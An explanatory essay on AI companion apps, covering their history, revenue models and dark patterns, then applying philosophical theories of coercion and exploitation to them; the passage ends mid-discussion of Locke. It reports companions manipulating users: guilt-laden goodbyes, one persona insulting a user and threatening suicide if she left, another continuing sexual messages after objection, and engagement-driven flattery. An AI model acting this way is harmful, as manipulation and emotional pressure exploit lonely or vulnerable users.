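# AI companions and vulnerable users: telling coercion from unfair exploitation

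## What AI companions are and how they make money

An AI companion is a chatbot that people design or use for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. The user talks with a character by text or voice for months or years, and the software stores what the user has told it. People use companions for conversation practice, comfort, sexual role-play and company. In late 2025 a Japanese woman, Yurina Noguchi, held a wedding ceremony with a character on her phone, though it had no legal force. Roughly one in five American adults have used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner, according to Psychiatric Times' *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (2026).

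The idea of an AI companion dates to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences into questions. People confided in it, which alarmed Weizenbaum. Commercial products came much later, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining companion chatbot*. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014. The American company Luka released Replika in 2017, after its founder had trained a model on the messages of a friend who had died. Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened it to the public a year later.

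### Dedicated apps and general chatbots

Some companies build and market products almost solely for companionship. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited five such apps in *Playing Games with My Heart* and found considerable variety. Replika gives each user a single character, an animated figure in a room they can decorate. Nomi also centres on a one-to-one relationship, though subscribers can create more characters. Character.AI, which was not among the five, has a library of more than eighteen million characters written by its users, and a newcomer can pick one and start talking.

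OpenAI and Anthropic designed ChatGPT and Claude as general chatbots, not companions, but some people use them for emotional and social support. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. By this definition, ChatGPT can be a companion to one user and a spreadsheet tutor to another.

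American legislators have also defined AI companions by what they do. A California law from October 2025 covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across many interactions. New York's narrower law, in force since November 2025, applies to systems that retain information between sessions to personalise the exchange, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Both laws exclude customer-service bots.

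The broad definition includes cases where the provider (the company that builds and runs the chatbot) never set out to create a relationship and may not know that one exists. This affects how much blame the provider deserves. The maker of a dedicated companion app doesn't have that excuse, because it sells attachment.

### How a companion works

An AI companion runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The model writes each reply by continuing the text it is given. On its own, it has no fixed character and retains nothing between sessions.

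The persona gives the companion its character. In its simplest form, it is a written description (name, age, job, manner of speaking) that the app places before the conversation so that the model continues in that voice. On some apps the provider writes the description, while on others users write their own or use one that a stranger has shared. Providers then add cues that make the output feel human. Court papers from a Texas case in December 2024 list several at Character.AI: a typing indicator, an occasional "um" or "uh", and pauses that imitate someone writing a message. These cues make users more likely to mistake the output for a person's but, as Rijo remarks, don't improve the answer.

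AI companions use memory to continue the relationship from one day to the next. The app saves facts from earlier conversations, selects those that seem relevant and inserts them into the model's input, so a character can ask on Thursday about Tuesday's job interview. Providers oversell this memory, and Rauh and colleagues list claims that it is "infinite" among the misleading statements they found. Replika also displays a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away, although the software did nothing in that time except generate the entries.

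The app can also start conversations by sending notifications to the user's phone, often in the persona's voice. In some, the persona says it is worried about the user's absence. The number of notifications varies a lot between products. Linky, one of the five audited apps, sent dozens a day.

The provider can also train the model on how people respond to it. In training on feedback, users or paid raters mark replies as good or bad, and the provider adjusts the model to make replies like those marked good more likely. Training on engagement instead uses measures of behaviour, such as how long a session lasted or whether the user came back the next day. If flattering replies keep people talking, training on engagement makes them more common, even if nobody instructs the model to flatter.

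It is hard to establish how many providers do this. Knox and colleagues name Xiaoice as a system that its developers explicitly optimised for engagement metrics. For the apps in the 2026 audit, the privacy terms did not make clear whether providers were allowed to train on users' conversations at all. Providers have a clear commercial motive, but that does not prove they do it, and a companion can hold a user's attention without such training simply because it is always available and attentive.

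### The size of the market

App counts and revenue figures differ widely, mostly because the firms that compile them define the category differently. The 2026 revenue figures come from PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) and from Rijo.

| Measure | Period | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active companion apps | 2022 | 16 | Rauh and colleagues |
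| Active companion apps | 2024 | 86 | Rauh and colleagues |
| Active companion apps with revenue | mid-2025 | 337 | Rijo |
| Companion apps in a survey of app-store listings | 2026 | 4,346 | Rijo |
| Consumer spending | first half of 2025 | $82 million | Rijo |
| Mobile revenue | first quarter of 2026 | $150 million | PYMNTS |
| Revenue of 214 romantic and adult apps | first half of 2026 | $162.8 million | Rijo |

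Appfigures, an app-analytics firm, counted only apps that earned money, so the jump from its 337 apps to Deepsee.io's 4,346 does not measure a year's growth. Deepsee.io, which checks the quality of advertising space, was studying age ratings in the app stores and had no reason to leave out apps without revenue. Revenue gives a better idea of the trend. In August 2025 the news site TechCrunch expected companion apps to take in $120 million that year, and they took in more than that in a single quarter of 2026. In the mid-2025 count, the top tenth of apps took 89% of the revenue.

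Nobody has a reliable count of AI companion users. Xiaoice's operator claims about 660 million, but that figure is unaudited. Character.AI reported about 12 million monthly active users to a bankruptcy court in October 2026, while Rijo gives more than 20 million for May 2026. Surveys give a better picture of how common AI companion use has become. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion, 52% used one regularly, and a third of the sample used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support or romance.

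### What each source of revenue rewards

The most detailed figures on the business come from Character.AI, which filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The chief executive, Colin Adams, set out its finances in a sworn declaration, which Rijo (2026) summarises in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. Revenue in August was $5.3 million, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. The company was losing $8–9 million a month. According to PYMNTS, computing alone cost it $56.1 million from January through August, or about $7 million a month, which is more than its August revenue.

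Active users spent about two hours a day on the platform on average, but August's revenue works out to roughly 44 cents per monthly user. Heavy use does not by itself make a provider rich, since every reply costs money to generate. The provider has to earn money from that use, and the behaviour it has reason to encourage depends on how it does so.

Character.AI charges a flat $9.99 a month for its paid tier, however many hours a subscriber spends talking. Providers that charge this way want subscribers to renew, and attachment is a good predictor of renewal. Psychiatric Times argues that the more bonded users feel, the more likely they are to "stay, pay, and return daily". Fewer than 5% of users across the category subscribe, so providers also have a strong interest in the moment when a free user runs into a locked feature and decides whether to pay.

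Providers that sell in-app currency benefit from frequent small purchases. The user buys coins or gems with real money and spends them inside the app, where prices in coins make it harder to keep track of the real cost. Enjoy-AI Town, a life-simulation app with AI characters, ties its currency closely to the user's relationships with them. Coins buy gifts that raise a character's intimacy score, a second currency called Hearts unlocks story chapters and key interactions, and a subscription lets users move through relationship levels faster. The app took in $3.01 million in the thirty days to 28 November 2026, nearly five times as much as in the previous thirty days, according to Huxiu's *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press. In August the provider had made free coins harder to earn. Revenue kept rising afterwards, so the change did not drive paying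 users off, though it may not have caused the growth.

Replika, Linky and Paradot also reward users with currency for their first visit of the day, and Linky and Paradot give more to users who turn on notifications.

Advertising earns a provider more when users stay longer and return more often, and it brings in revenue from people who never pay. Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025 and raised its monthly advertising revenue from about $0.5 million to $2.5 million in thirteen months. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video ad whenever the user opens a chat. A newer kind of ad appears inside the conversation and is matched to its subject, which gives the provider a reason to welcome users disclosing more as well as staying longer.

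Of the ways companion companies make money, data gives them the most direct reason to encourage users to disclose personal information, but its value is the hardest to estimate. Character.AI's declaration lists subscriptions and advertising, not data sales, as the main sources of revenue. The value of the records became visible only when the company put itself up for auction. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported an opening offer of $10 million for the data, which state attorneys general say includes chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts. The company disputes the description, saying that the buyer wants to run the platform and that the chats are included so that users can continue them. Even by the company's account, intimate conversations are part of what makes the business worth buying.

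### Dark patterns

Providers pursue this revenue through screen design as well as conversation, and researchers call some of these designs dark patterns. Rauh and colleagues adopt the definition that Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer proposed in 2021. Under this definition, a dark pattern is an interface that alters the choices open to users, or distorts the information they receive, in a way that benefits the designer and leaves users worse off. It counts as a dark pattern "regardless of designer intent". For example, an app might alter choices by placing a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" for declining, or distort information by revealing the price of a feature only after the user has started to use it.

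Because the definition leaves out intent, outsiders can judge a payment screen without access to anyone's emails. The definition also covers dark patterns that no employee planned, which can arise when a provider tries two versions of a screen and keeps the one that sells more. But it still requires a judgement about welfare, and people can reasonably disagree about that. A daily reward that brings a lonely user back to something they enjoy is not obviously harmful, and the auditors differed over where ordinary marketing ends.

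### User, persona and provider

The user is the person who talks to the companion, pays for it and shares personal information with it. The persona is the character that appears to answer. The provider builds and runs the companion and collects the money. Only the user and the provider can own anything, make a contract or face a lawsuit. The persona is text, a picture and perhaps a voice, all of which the provider can change overnight.

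Users' feelings, though, attach to the persona. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who wrote on Reddit, in about 2022, that they could not face the character after realising that its existence depended on their conversations. The user wanted to know how to make sure that it could "go on without me". The persona could answer that question, but only Luka, which controlled the servers and the rules on deleting accounts, could affect whether the persona continued.

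The persona's words often fit the provider's interests, because a kind reply pleases the user and a pleased user stays. But the two can conflict, because the model generates affectionate lines to suit the character and the conversation, while the provider separately sets prices, paywalls and reminders to bring in revenue. Nothing in the design makes those business decisions match the affection the persona expresses. A friend who cared about the user would sometimes advise spending less, saying less or logging off, and that advice costs the provider money. Replika's character appears in the background of the subscription screen and expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it, but the payment goes to Luka. When an auditor announced a plan to delete Nomi, the companion begged the auditor to stay in the name of friendship, and researchers at Harvard Business School have recorded manipulative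 goodbyes from other companions.

The gap also appears when the persona promises more than the provider has committed to. A character may say it will always be there, but in October the company behind Character.AI told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if it received no suitable bid. According to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and a court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December. If the judge approves the sale, adult users will still have the same characters and chat histories in January, but they will pay their subscriptions to a company that did not exist before November.

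## When a companion's message counts as coercion

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. People also use the word for advertising, family expectations and almost any other strong pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, like most philosophers, uses it more narrowly and excludes disapproval, wheedling and emotional manipulation. The guilt appeals that some companions make when users say goodbye are therefore not coercion in this sense unless they contain a threat. Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates physical coercion, such as imprisonment, from volitional coercion, in which the victim acts to avoid harm. A chatbot cannot physically confine anyone, so any coercion on a companion app has to work through messages or through the provider's control of the service.

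### Nozick's conditions

The modern debate goes back to a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He looked for conditions that all hold when one party, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing some act A, and that never all hold otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified list of six:

1. P wants to stop Q from choosing A.
2. P communicates something to Q.
3. The message is that if Q does A, P will make something happen that leaves A less attractive to Q than not doing it.
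4. Q finds the message credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q holds back partly to make the threatened outcome less likely.

In a street robbery, A is keeping the wallet and the threatened outcome is a bullet.

Nozick built his full list of conditions for coercion by finding cases that simpler versions got wrong, and a course handout, *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), goes through them in order. Suppose someone hears "One more step, and you are dead!" and stops, thinking the speaker has noticed a loose rock overhead, when the speaker meant to shoot. The listener stopped out of caution and was not coerced, so Nozick requires the listener to understand that the speaker is making a threat. A person can also understand a threat but give way for some other reason. In Kiener's example, a robbery victim thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity for the robber. Similarly, a user who stays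 in a conversation because they feel sorry for the character has not been coerced, even if they later regret staying.

Nozick also does not count "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off" as coercion, because it makes talking pointless but leaves the talker no worse off than silence would. For the same reason, a persona does not coerce a user by saying it will stop talking if they log off. But Nozick does count a successful bluff as coercion, even if the speaker could not have carried out the threat and the victim could safely have ignored it.

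Condition 5 means that coercion has to succeed. If Q defies the threat, P has only attempted to coerce. Most theorists agree with Nozick about this, but some, including the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, count the technique as coercive even if it fails.

The six conditions still do not separate threats from warnings. Nozick's example is a factory owner who tells workers that the plant will close if they vote for a union. The owner is warning them if a unionised plant would lose money and the owner would close it for that reason, but threatening them if the owner has no sufficient reason to close except to make the union less attractive. Loi, Hauser and Christen (2020), in *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance*, rewrite condition 3 so that P must make Q's options worse and must intend the consequence to make A less desirable.

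A companion provider's shutdown announcement can be a warning or a threat. Character.AI's announcement that it would close without a suitable bid was a warning, because the company was losing money and the closure depended on buyers, not on anything users did. A financially healthy provider would be making a threat if it announced an unnecessary closure to push users into annual plans.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

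Threats and offers have the same logical form. A gunman who says "Your money or your life" is committing robbery, but a drug company with a life-saving medicine could give a patient the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes threats from offers by taking whichever of the proposal's two outcomes the recipient likes less and comparing it with a baseline. For the robber's victim, that outcome is keeping the wallet and getting hurt, which is worse than the normal situation of keeping it unhurt, so the robber is making a threat. For a holiday salesman's customer, it is paying nothing and getting no holiday, which is no worse than the customer's situation before the proposal, so the salesman is making an offer.

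An app that charges new users for a romantic setting is like the salesman. A charge is harder to classify when the user's character has been their partner for two years, because people can disagree about the user's position before the proposal.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". This can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen, and he gave a case in which the two differ. A slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer when compared with what usually happens, but a threat when compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave at all.

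In Nozick's case of the addict's supplier, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now also demands that the addict do something disagreeable, such as beating somebody up. This is a threat to cut off a regular supply if the baseline is the expected course of events. But if the dealer ought not to sell drugs at all, a refusal leaves the addict no worse off than morality requires, so the demand isn't a threat by the moral baseline. Nozick resolved both this case and the slave case by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline and the addict prefers the expected one, so both face threats.

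Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* used the moral baseline throughout. On his account, P makes a threat by proposing to leave Q worse off than Q ought to be, which usually means violating Q's rights. He also required that Q have no reasonable choice except to give in. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, illustrates the appeal of this view with two pharmacists who each ask a customer in urgent need for $50 before handing over a medicine. One runs a private business and charges a reasonable price. The other has a public duty to dispense the medicine free and wants a bribe. The customer has the same choice in both cases, but only the corrupt pharmacist seems to coerce, because the customer had a right to get the medicine from him free.

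The moral baseline works less well for intimate relationships. In another of Garnett's cases, a person deeply in love learns that their partner will leave unless they cut ties with their religious community, and they comply. Nobody has a right to a continued relationship, so on Wertheimer's view there is no coercion, yet many people think there is. Garnett answers that "coercion" has two senses. It can mean a wrong that excuses the victim or voids an agreement, or it can mean something bad in a person's life, which is being subject to another's will. The lover is coerced only in the second sense. Something similar could be true of a user who changes their life to keep a companion, but only if the demand expresses someone's will.

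Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, objected to the expected-course baseline because of how it treats ordinary price rises. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but surely hasn't threatened them. A second handout from the same course, *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), explains that he suggested a subtraction baseline instead, which compares the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never stepped in. Without the merchant, customers couldn't buy the merchant's bread at any price, so a price rise is only a worse offer.

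By that reasoning, a drug dealer also seems to make an addict an offer, since the addict would have no dose without the dealer. Frankfurt avoided this result by adding that withholding a benefit becomes a threat when P has Q "in his power". This requires that Q cannot readily get the benefit elsewhere, that Q's welfare would get significantly worse without it, and that P demands an unfair or improper price. The addict's case meets all three conditions, while someone buying bread can usually go to another shop. A theory of exploitation is needed to explain what makes a price unfair, but dependence and need already separate the two cases, and both matter a great deal for AI companions.

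### Coercive offers and the power to enforce

On most of these accounts, only threats coerce. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) argues that some offers do too. Zimmerman thought coercion was wrong because of what it does to freedom, and he rejected the moral baseline because it explains the wrong by P's earlier obligations instead. He therefore kept the expected-course baseline and accepted that the slave owner makes an offer. He argued that the offer coerces because the slave would much prefer a different, feasible starting point and the owner actively prevents the slave from reaching it.

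His main example has two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a worker from the mainland, leaves him on the beach and then offers him a bad job as an alternative to starving. The other makes the same offer but had no part in the kidnapping. Zimmerman said that both may exploit the worker but only the kidnapper coerces him. He made the same distinction between a trader who quietly corners the market in penicillin and one who happens to own the last supply after an accident destroys the rest. Intention also matters in some cases. Zimmerman thought a prosecutor makes a coercive offer if he brings a heavy charge to frighten a suspect into a plea bargain, but not if he brings it because the evidence supports it.

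The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the kidnapping is coercive, not the job offer, and that the dispute may be mostly about words. That seems right, but Zimmerman's test is still useful. If a provider sells relief from distress, it matters whether the provider caused the distress in order to sell the relief.

Scott Anderson thinks the debate about baselines focuses too much on the victim. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and the Importance of the Coercer* (2008), he compared a man with a real gun to a child with an obvious toy water pistol. Both could meet Nozick's conditions for the coercer, since both can make a threat and expect it to work, but only the man can coerce anyone. In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), Anderson therefore defined coercion by the coercer's power. The coercer creates or draws on a large difference in power and uses it to constrain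 what the other person can do, as police, robbers and gangsters do.

A provider's control over the character and the service gives it power, but it is less clear whether this power is the kind that coercion requires. Anderson's main examples involve force and violence, though he also allows for threats to use other powers that would leave the victim needing to comply. A provider that withdraws a chatbot hurts some users badly but doesn't disable them as a jailer disables a prisoner, so his approach gives only qualified support to calling withdrawal coercive.

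### What companions did to sixteen young adults

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives the most detailed account of companions resisting their users' attempts to leave. Chen and Hiniker interviewed sixteen people from seven countries, for 66 minutes on average, who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. All were aged 18 to 25 during the relationship. Thirteen of them then supplied excerpts from their chats in response to diary prompts. Some participants used dedicated apps such as Replika, Nomi and Character.AI, while others had relationships with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok.

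The companions often moved the relationship forward themselves. One participant, who used Claude and Gemini, received an essay that ended with thanks to "my human partner", and the romance began when she accepted the description. Some characters insisted that they were real, and others sided with users against parents or boyfriends. Many ended each reply with a question, even when the conversation had reached a natural end.

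The companions also expressed needs. One woman's companion asked every morning whether she really loved him, and would not accept her assurances. When a man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied by wondering whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. While another woman was visiting her human boyfriend, her Character.AI companion sent notifications asking where she was and saying "I could be better". Two women objected to sexual messages. One companion apologised and then started again, while the other called sexuality part of his nature.

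These messages are not coercion in Nozick's sense, because they attach no penalty to a choice. The clearest exception involved a 21-year-old woman on Character.AI. Her companion was a user-made character based on a mentally ill figure in a novel she didn't know. He seemed gentlemanly at first, but later he called her an idiot and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, he begged her to stay and said he would kill himself if she left.

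A 23-year-old woman using an app called BIMOBIMO described a different kind of pressure. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would angrily block her, and she had to win him back. The app gave her a fixed number of free messages each day. She said arguments used them up quickly, "and then you have to pay for more".

The message limit alone is an ordinary offer. It applied every day, and a user who refused to pay still got the expected number of free messages. Nobody told her that the character would stay angry unless she paid. But the quarrel made the extra messages worth more to her. If the provider had tuned the character to start fights in order to sell more messages, it would resemble the kidnapper in Zimmerman's island example, who creates the need and then charges to meet it. If the fights were a by-product of jealous-boyfriend role-play, the provider would be more like the second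 factory owner. Chen and Hiniker show that the quarrels led to the paywall, but they had no access to the provider's design decisions, so they cannot show whether it intended the fights to sell messages.

For the same reason, their conclusion that companions "are designed to hold onto their users" goes further than their evidence. They saw the companions' output and heard how users experienced it. An outsider can reasonably call the pattern harmful, but showing that it was intended requires other evidence, such as training targets or internal messages.

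The sample has other limits, most of which Chen and Hiniker acknowledge. With only sixteen participants, the study cannot show how common any behaviour is. The researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people who had already posted about their relationships, so heavy users and people with striking stories may be over-represented. Participants chose which chats to share, and stigma may have affected both what they shared and who took part. The study shows that these behaviours occur on several apps and in several countries, but it gives no basis for saying that a typical companion threatens its user.

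### A threat from someone who does not exist

An obvious objection to calling the suicide message coercive is that the character was fictional. If nobody could carry out the threat, perhaps nobody coerced anyone.

The first part of this objection is weaker than it seems, because a threat can be coercive even when it can't be carried out. A robber with an unloaded gun can't shoot, but his victim still hands over the money under coercion. Garnett describes a highwayman who, unknown to anyone, would have collapsed from a heart attack if his victim had resisted, and the victim who pays him has also been coerced. Both cases count as coercion because of what the victim believes.

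But the woman on Character.AI did not believe a person would die. She told the researchers that the message frightened her because "although it's not a real person, it's also not a light topic", and it left her scared to try another AI relationship. Her fear alone doesn't meet Nozick's fourth condition, which concerns whether she believed the threatened outcome would follow. On this point the message was closer to Anderson's water pistol than to the unloaded gun.

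The threatened outcome can also be described as a scene the app could easily have produced if she had said goodbye, in which a character she had loved killed himself and blamed her for it. She had good reason to expect such a scene, and reading it would have hurt. But she could have closed the app. Frankfurt concluded that a robber does not have a victim in his power if the victim has magic boots that allow instant, effortless escape. Closing an app takes as little physical effort as using the boots, but it is emotionally difficult for someone attached to the character, so the comparison fits some users better than others.

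Even on this description, two conditions for coercion are in doubt. Chen and Hiniker list the relationship as over and do not report that the threat delayed her leaving. If it didn't, this was at most attempted coercion. It is also unclear who attempted it. Kiener notes that almost all theorists require the coercer to be a person or group, and the persona is neither. Another user had written the character, and nothing suggests that that user or the company wanted this message sent to her. Whether the model itself could have the relevant aims is a separate question. Without some such agent, the message had the form and some of the effects of a threat, but no one was coercing her. The company may still be to blame for failing to prevent it.

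The objection is much weaker when the threat comes from the provider. A company has aims, and it can carry out a threat to remove a character, its memories or its romantic behaviour. Suppose a persona says "Don't let them take me away" beside a payment button, and the provider will delete the character if the user does not pay. The character's fear is invented, but the user is right to believe that they will lose the companion. Whether the provider is making a threat depends on the baseline against which that loss is judged.

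### Replika's change in February 2023

Providers have already shown how much users can lose this way. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened after Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data on 3 February 2023. The regulator cited reports that minors could see sexual content, and gave Luka, the company behind Replika, twenty days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Characters that had answered sexual messages in kind now replied "let's change the subject".

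Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their character. Many described the change as a rejection or a bereavement, and one user quoted in *AI Gossip* (2025) compared it to being in love when "your partner got a damn lobotomy". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The share of posts about mental health on the Replika forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). That share is still small, and it doesn't measure how many people became ill. But De Freitas and colleagues also found that active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend, so the grief is plausible.

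Luka did not coerce users by taking away a character they valued, because it demanded nothing of them. Users could do nothing to keep the old character, so the removal was not meant to discourage any act. Even severe harm is not coercion under Nozick's analysis without a conditional proposal, whichever baseline one uses.

Loi and colleagues argue that a consequence cannot be a threat if the law requires someone to bring it about. Luka also could not use this argument for its American users. The Italian order covered Italians' data, and Luka chose to change the product for Americans as well.

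On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to the earlier version. Erotic role-play was again available to paying users, as it had been before the change. If the terms were the same as before, this was not a threat. But suppose Luka had demanded an extra $100 to bring each partner back. That would be an offer compared with the weeks of "let's change the subject", because users who refused would stay where they were, but a threat compared with January, because Luka would be withholding something they had expected to keep.

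Zimmerman discusses a case with the same structure, in which a dictator takes away his subjects' civil rights and then returns them one at a time in exchange for disagreeable tasks. Each exchange leaves the subjects better off than they were just before it, yet Zimmerman counts the offers as coercive because the dictator took his subjects out of the position they preferred. His point about intention would matter in the imagined Replika case, because a provider that removed a feature to satisfy a regulator, and only later thought of charging for its return, is less like the dictator than one that planned the sale from the start.

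The subtraction baseline is hard to apply here. If one subtracts only the update, users who refuse the $100 are worse off than they would have been. If one subtracts Luka altogether, they would never have had the companion, so they would have nothing to mourn. Frankfurt's test works well for a stranger who intervenes once in someone's life, but less well for a company that has been part of it for years.

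### Raising the price of an existing companion

A price rise contains a demand. Suppose a subscriber has paid $20 a month for two years. The provider then announces that the price will rise to $40, and that the character will lose its memories and romantic setting if the subscriber does not pay.

Loi and colleagues discuss a similar case, insurers that charge customers more if they refuse digital tracking. They use an expected-course baseline but define it by what a reasonable customer would expect, including inflation and other normal increases. A larger increase makes the customer worse off, but it is only a warning if the company has to raise prices to stay in business. It becomes a threat when the company could have kept the old terms and worsens them to steer customers towards the choice it wants. Companion providers can point to their computing costs to justify an increase, but Loi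 and colleagues admit that even insiders may disagree about whether one was necessary.

They reject Wertheimer's moral baseline for this purpose because almost nothing would count as a threat under it. Customers rarely have a moral right to a particular price. The main exception is when a provider has promised one, and companion providers do make such promises. Replika, for example, has sold lifetime subscriptions for $299.99. If a provider later told lifetime subscribers to pay again or lose the features they had bought, that would be a threat under both the moral baseline and the expected one.

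The accounts give different verdicts on the two imagined cases:

| Account | Selling back a feature the provider removed | Doubling the price of an existing companion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected course | Threat if measured from before the removal, offer if measured from after it | Threat if the rise goes beyond what users could expect and costs do not require it |
| Moral baseline (Wertheimer) | Offer, unless the provider owed users the feature | Offer, unless the provider had promised the old price |
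| Subtraction baseline (Frankfurt) | Depends on whether one subtracts the removal or the whole service | Poorer offer, unless the user is in the provider's power |
| Coercive offers (Zimmerman) | Coercive if the provider removed the feature in order to sell it back | Coercive only if the provider blocks a better alternative |

For a companion app's user, a better alternative might be moving the character and its memories to another app. A provider that deliberately blocked this to keep subscribers paying would come closer to Zimmerman's kidnapper. A provider that merely offered no transfer service would not, because it would be failing to help users leave rather than preventing them from leaving.

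None of the baselines is right for every case, but the examples of the merchant and the addict's supplier suggest looking at how much the customer depends on one seller. This dependence separates the merchant, whose unexpected price rise is not enough for a threat, from the supplier, who can make a threat even though the addict had no right to the old terms. A companion user cannot buy the same character from a competitor, so the first part of Frankfurt's test is easy to meet. The second part, serious harm to the user's welfare, varies from person to person. Someone who chats for fun can cancel easily, but someone whose closest relationship is with the character may not be able to, and for that person an improper price can make the same email a threat.

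Even if a user pays after a companion's threat, the threat may not have coerced them. Loi and colleagues would call it coercion if the user paid to avoid the threatened loss, even if they could have found another provider. But Frankfurt thought that a person who weighs up a threat and gives in because that seems most reasonable has still made their own choice. Coercion in his strict sense requires a motive that the victim cannot control, and a subscription record will not show whether a user had one.

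## What makes taking advantage of someone unfair

Frankfurt thought that a seller with power over a buyer makes a threat by demanding an unfair price, which leaves open what makes a price unfair. Theories of exploitation address that question. To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) also describes it as using another person's vulnerability for one's own benefit, and notes that this is not always wrong. For example, a chess player does nothing wrong by exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence.

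Exploitation differs from coercion mainly in that it needs no threat. A coercer makes it worse for someone to refuse, while an exploiter can leave them free to refuse and benefit because their alternatives were already bad. In Zimmerman's island example, the second factory owner threatened nobody and gave a starving man an extra option, but could still have exploited him by offering such a bad job.

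Suppose a recently widowed man pays $20 a month for a companion app, about what rival apps charge, and feels better for it. Late one night he tells the character that he has nobody else, and the app offers him a voice call with the character for another $60. He can say no and keep everything he had before, so the offer is not coercive. Philosophers disagree about whether it is exploitative, and some would also question the $20 subscription.

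### Gain, harm and background

The exploiter has to gain something, which separates exploitation from other kinds of mistreatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts senior doctors who insult medical students, and gain nothing from the abuse, with a hospital that benefits from working its interns long hours for low pay. The Character.AI companion that called a young woman an idiot was abusive, as the doctors were. The company exploited her only if it gained something, for instance because the quarrels kept her on the app.

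Someone can exploit another person without making an overall profit. A seller who takes an unfair sum from a buyer and then loses it to unforeseen costs has still exploited the buyer. Character.AI's monthly losses therefore do not settle whether it exploits its subscribers.

Harmful exploitation leaves the victim worse off than before, and worse off than they were entitled to be. Other exploitation benefits both sides. Suppose a trader sells water for $1,000 to a hiker lost in the desert. The sale saves her life, so she is better off than with no sale, but she is worse off than with a fair one. The choice of baseline therefore matters here, as it did for coercion. Philosophers have concentrated on these mutually beneficial cases because harmful exploitation usually involves force or fraud, which are wrong anyway. The widower's case could be either kind. If the app leaves him poorer and more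 withdrawn than he would otherwise have been, any exploitation is harmful, but if it comforts him while overcharging him, both sides gain.

A single transaction can be exploitative, and so can a whole structure, such as an economy whose rules let one group profit unfairly from another. The philosopher Gabriel Wollner thinks a structure is exploitative when it puts someone in a position where the way to maximise revenue is to take unfair advantage of others. A companion company whose competitors all sell attachment could be in that position. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the source of a vulnerability from whoever profits from it. Social conditions may have caused the widower's loneliness, but the company is what profits from it.

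### Locke's anchor and the fair price

The simplest theory of a fair deal is that it splits the gains equally, but this fails as a test for exploitation. If a seller would accept $50 for a television and a buyer would pay up to $100, the trade creates a gain of $50, and a price of $75 gives each of them half. But if the desert hiker values her life at $1 million, she gains $999,000 by buying the water and the trader gets about 0.1% of the total gain, so by this measure she is exploiting him. A user who pays $20 a month for a companion they could hardly bear to lose would likewise be exploiting the provider.

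The mathematician John Nash proposed a more refined division in 1950. For each possible deal, he multiplied the two sides' gains compared with no deal, then chose the deal with the largest product. Suppose a companion costs the provider $10 a month to run and a user would pay at most $30. If both sides value each dollar equally, the product at price *p* is (30 − *p*)(*p* − 10), which is largest at $20. If the user were lonelier and would pay up to $90, the recommended price would rise to $50, although the companion and its running cost would be the same. Nash's method describes what rational bargainers would agree on, but it takes their situations as given, so a seller gets more when the buyer is desperate.

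John Locke treated desperation differently in *Venditio*, a short tract of 1661. He held that the just price is the market price at the place of sale. A merchant may charge more for corn at Dunkirk, where there is almost a famine, than at Ostend, where conditions are normal, provided the buyers can afford it. If he charged less, speculators would buy the corn and resell it at the higher price. And merchants who could not offset their losses in bad markets with profits in good ones would soon stop trading.

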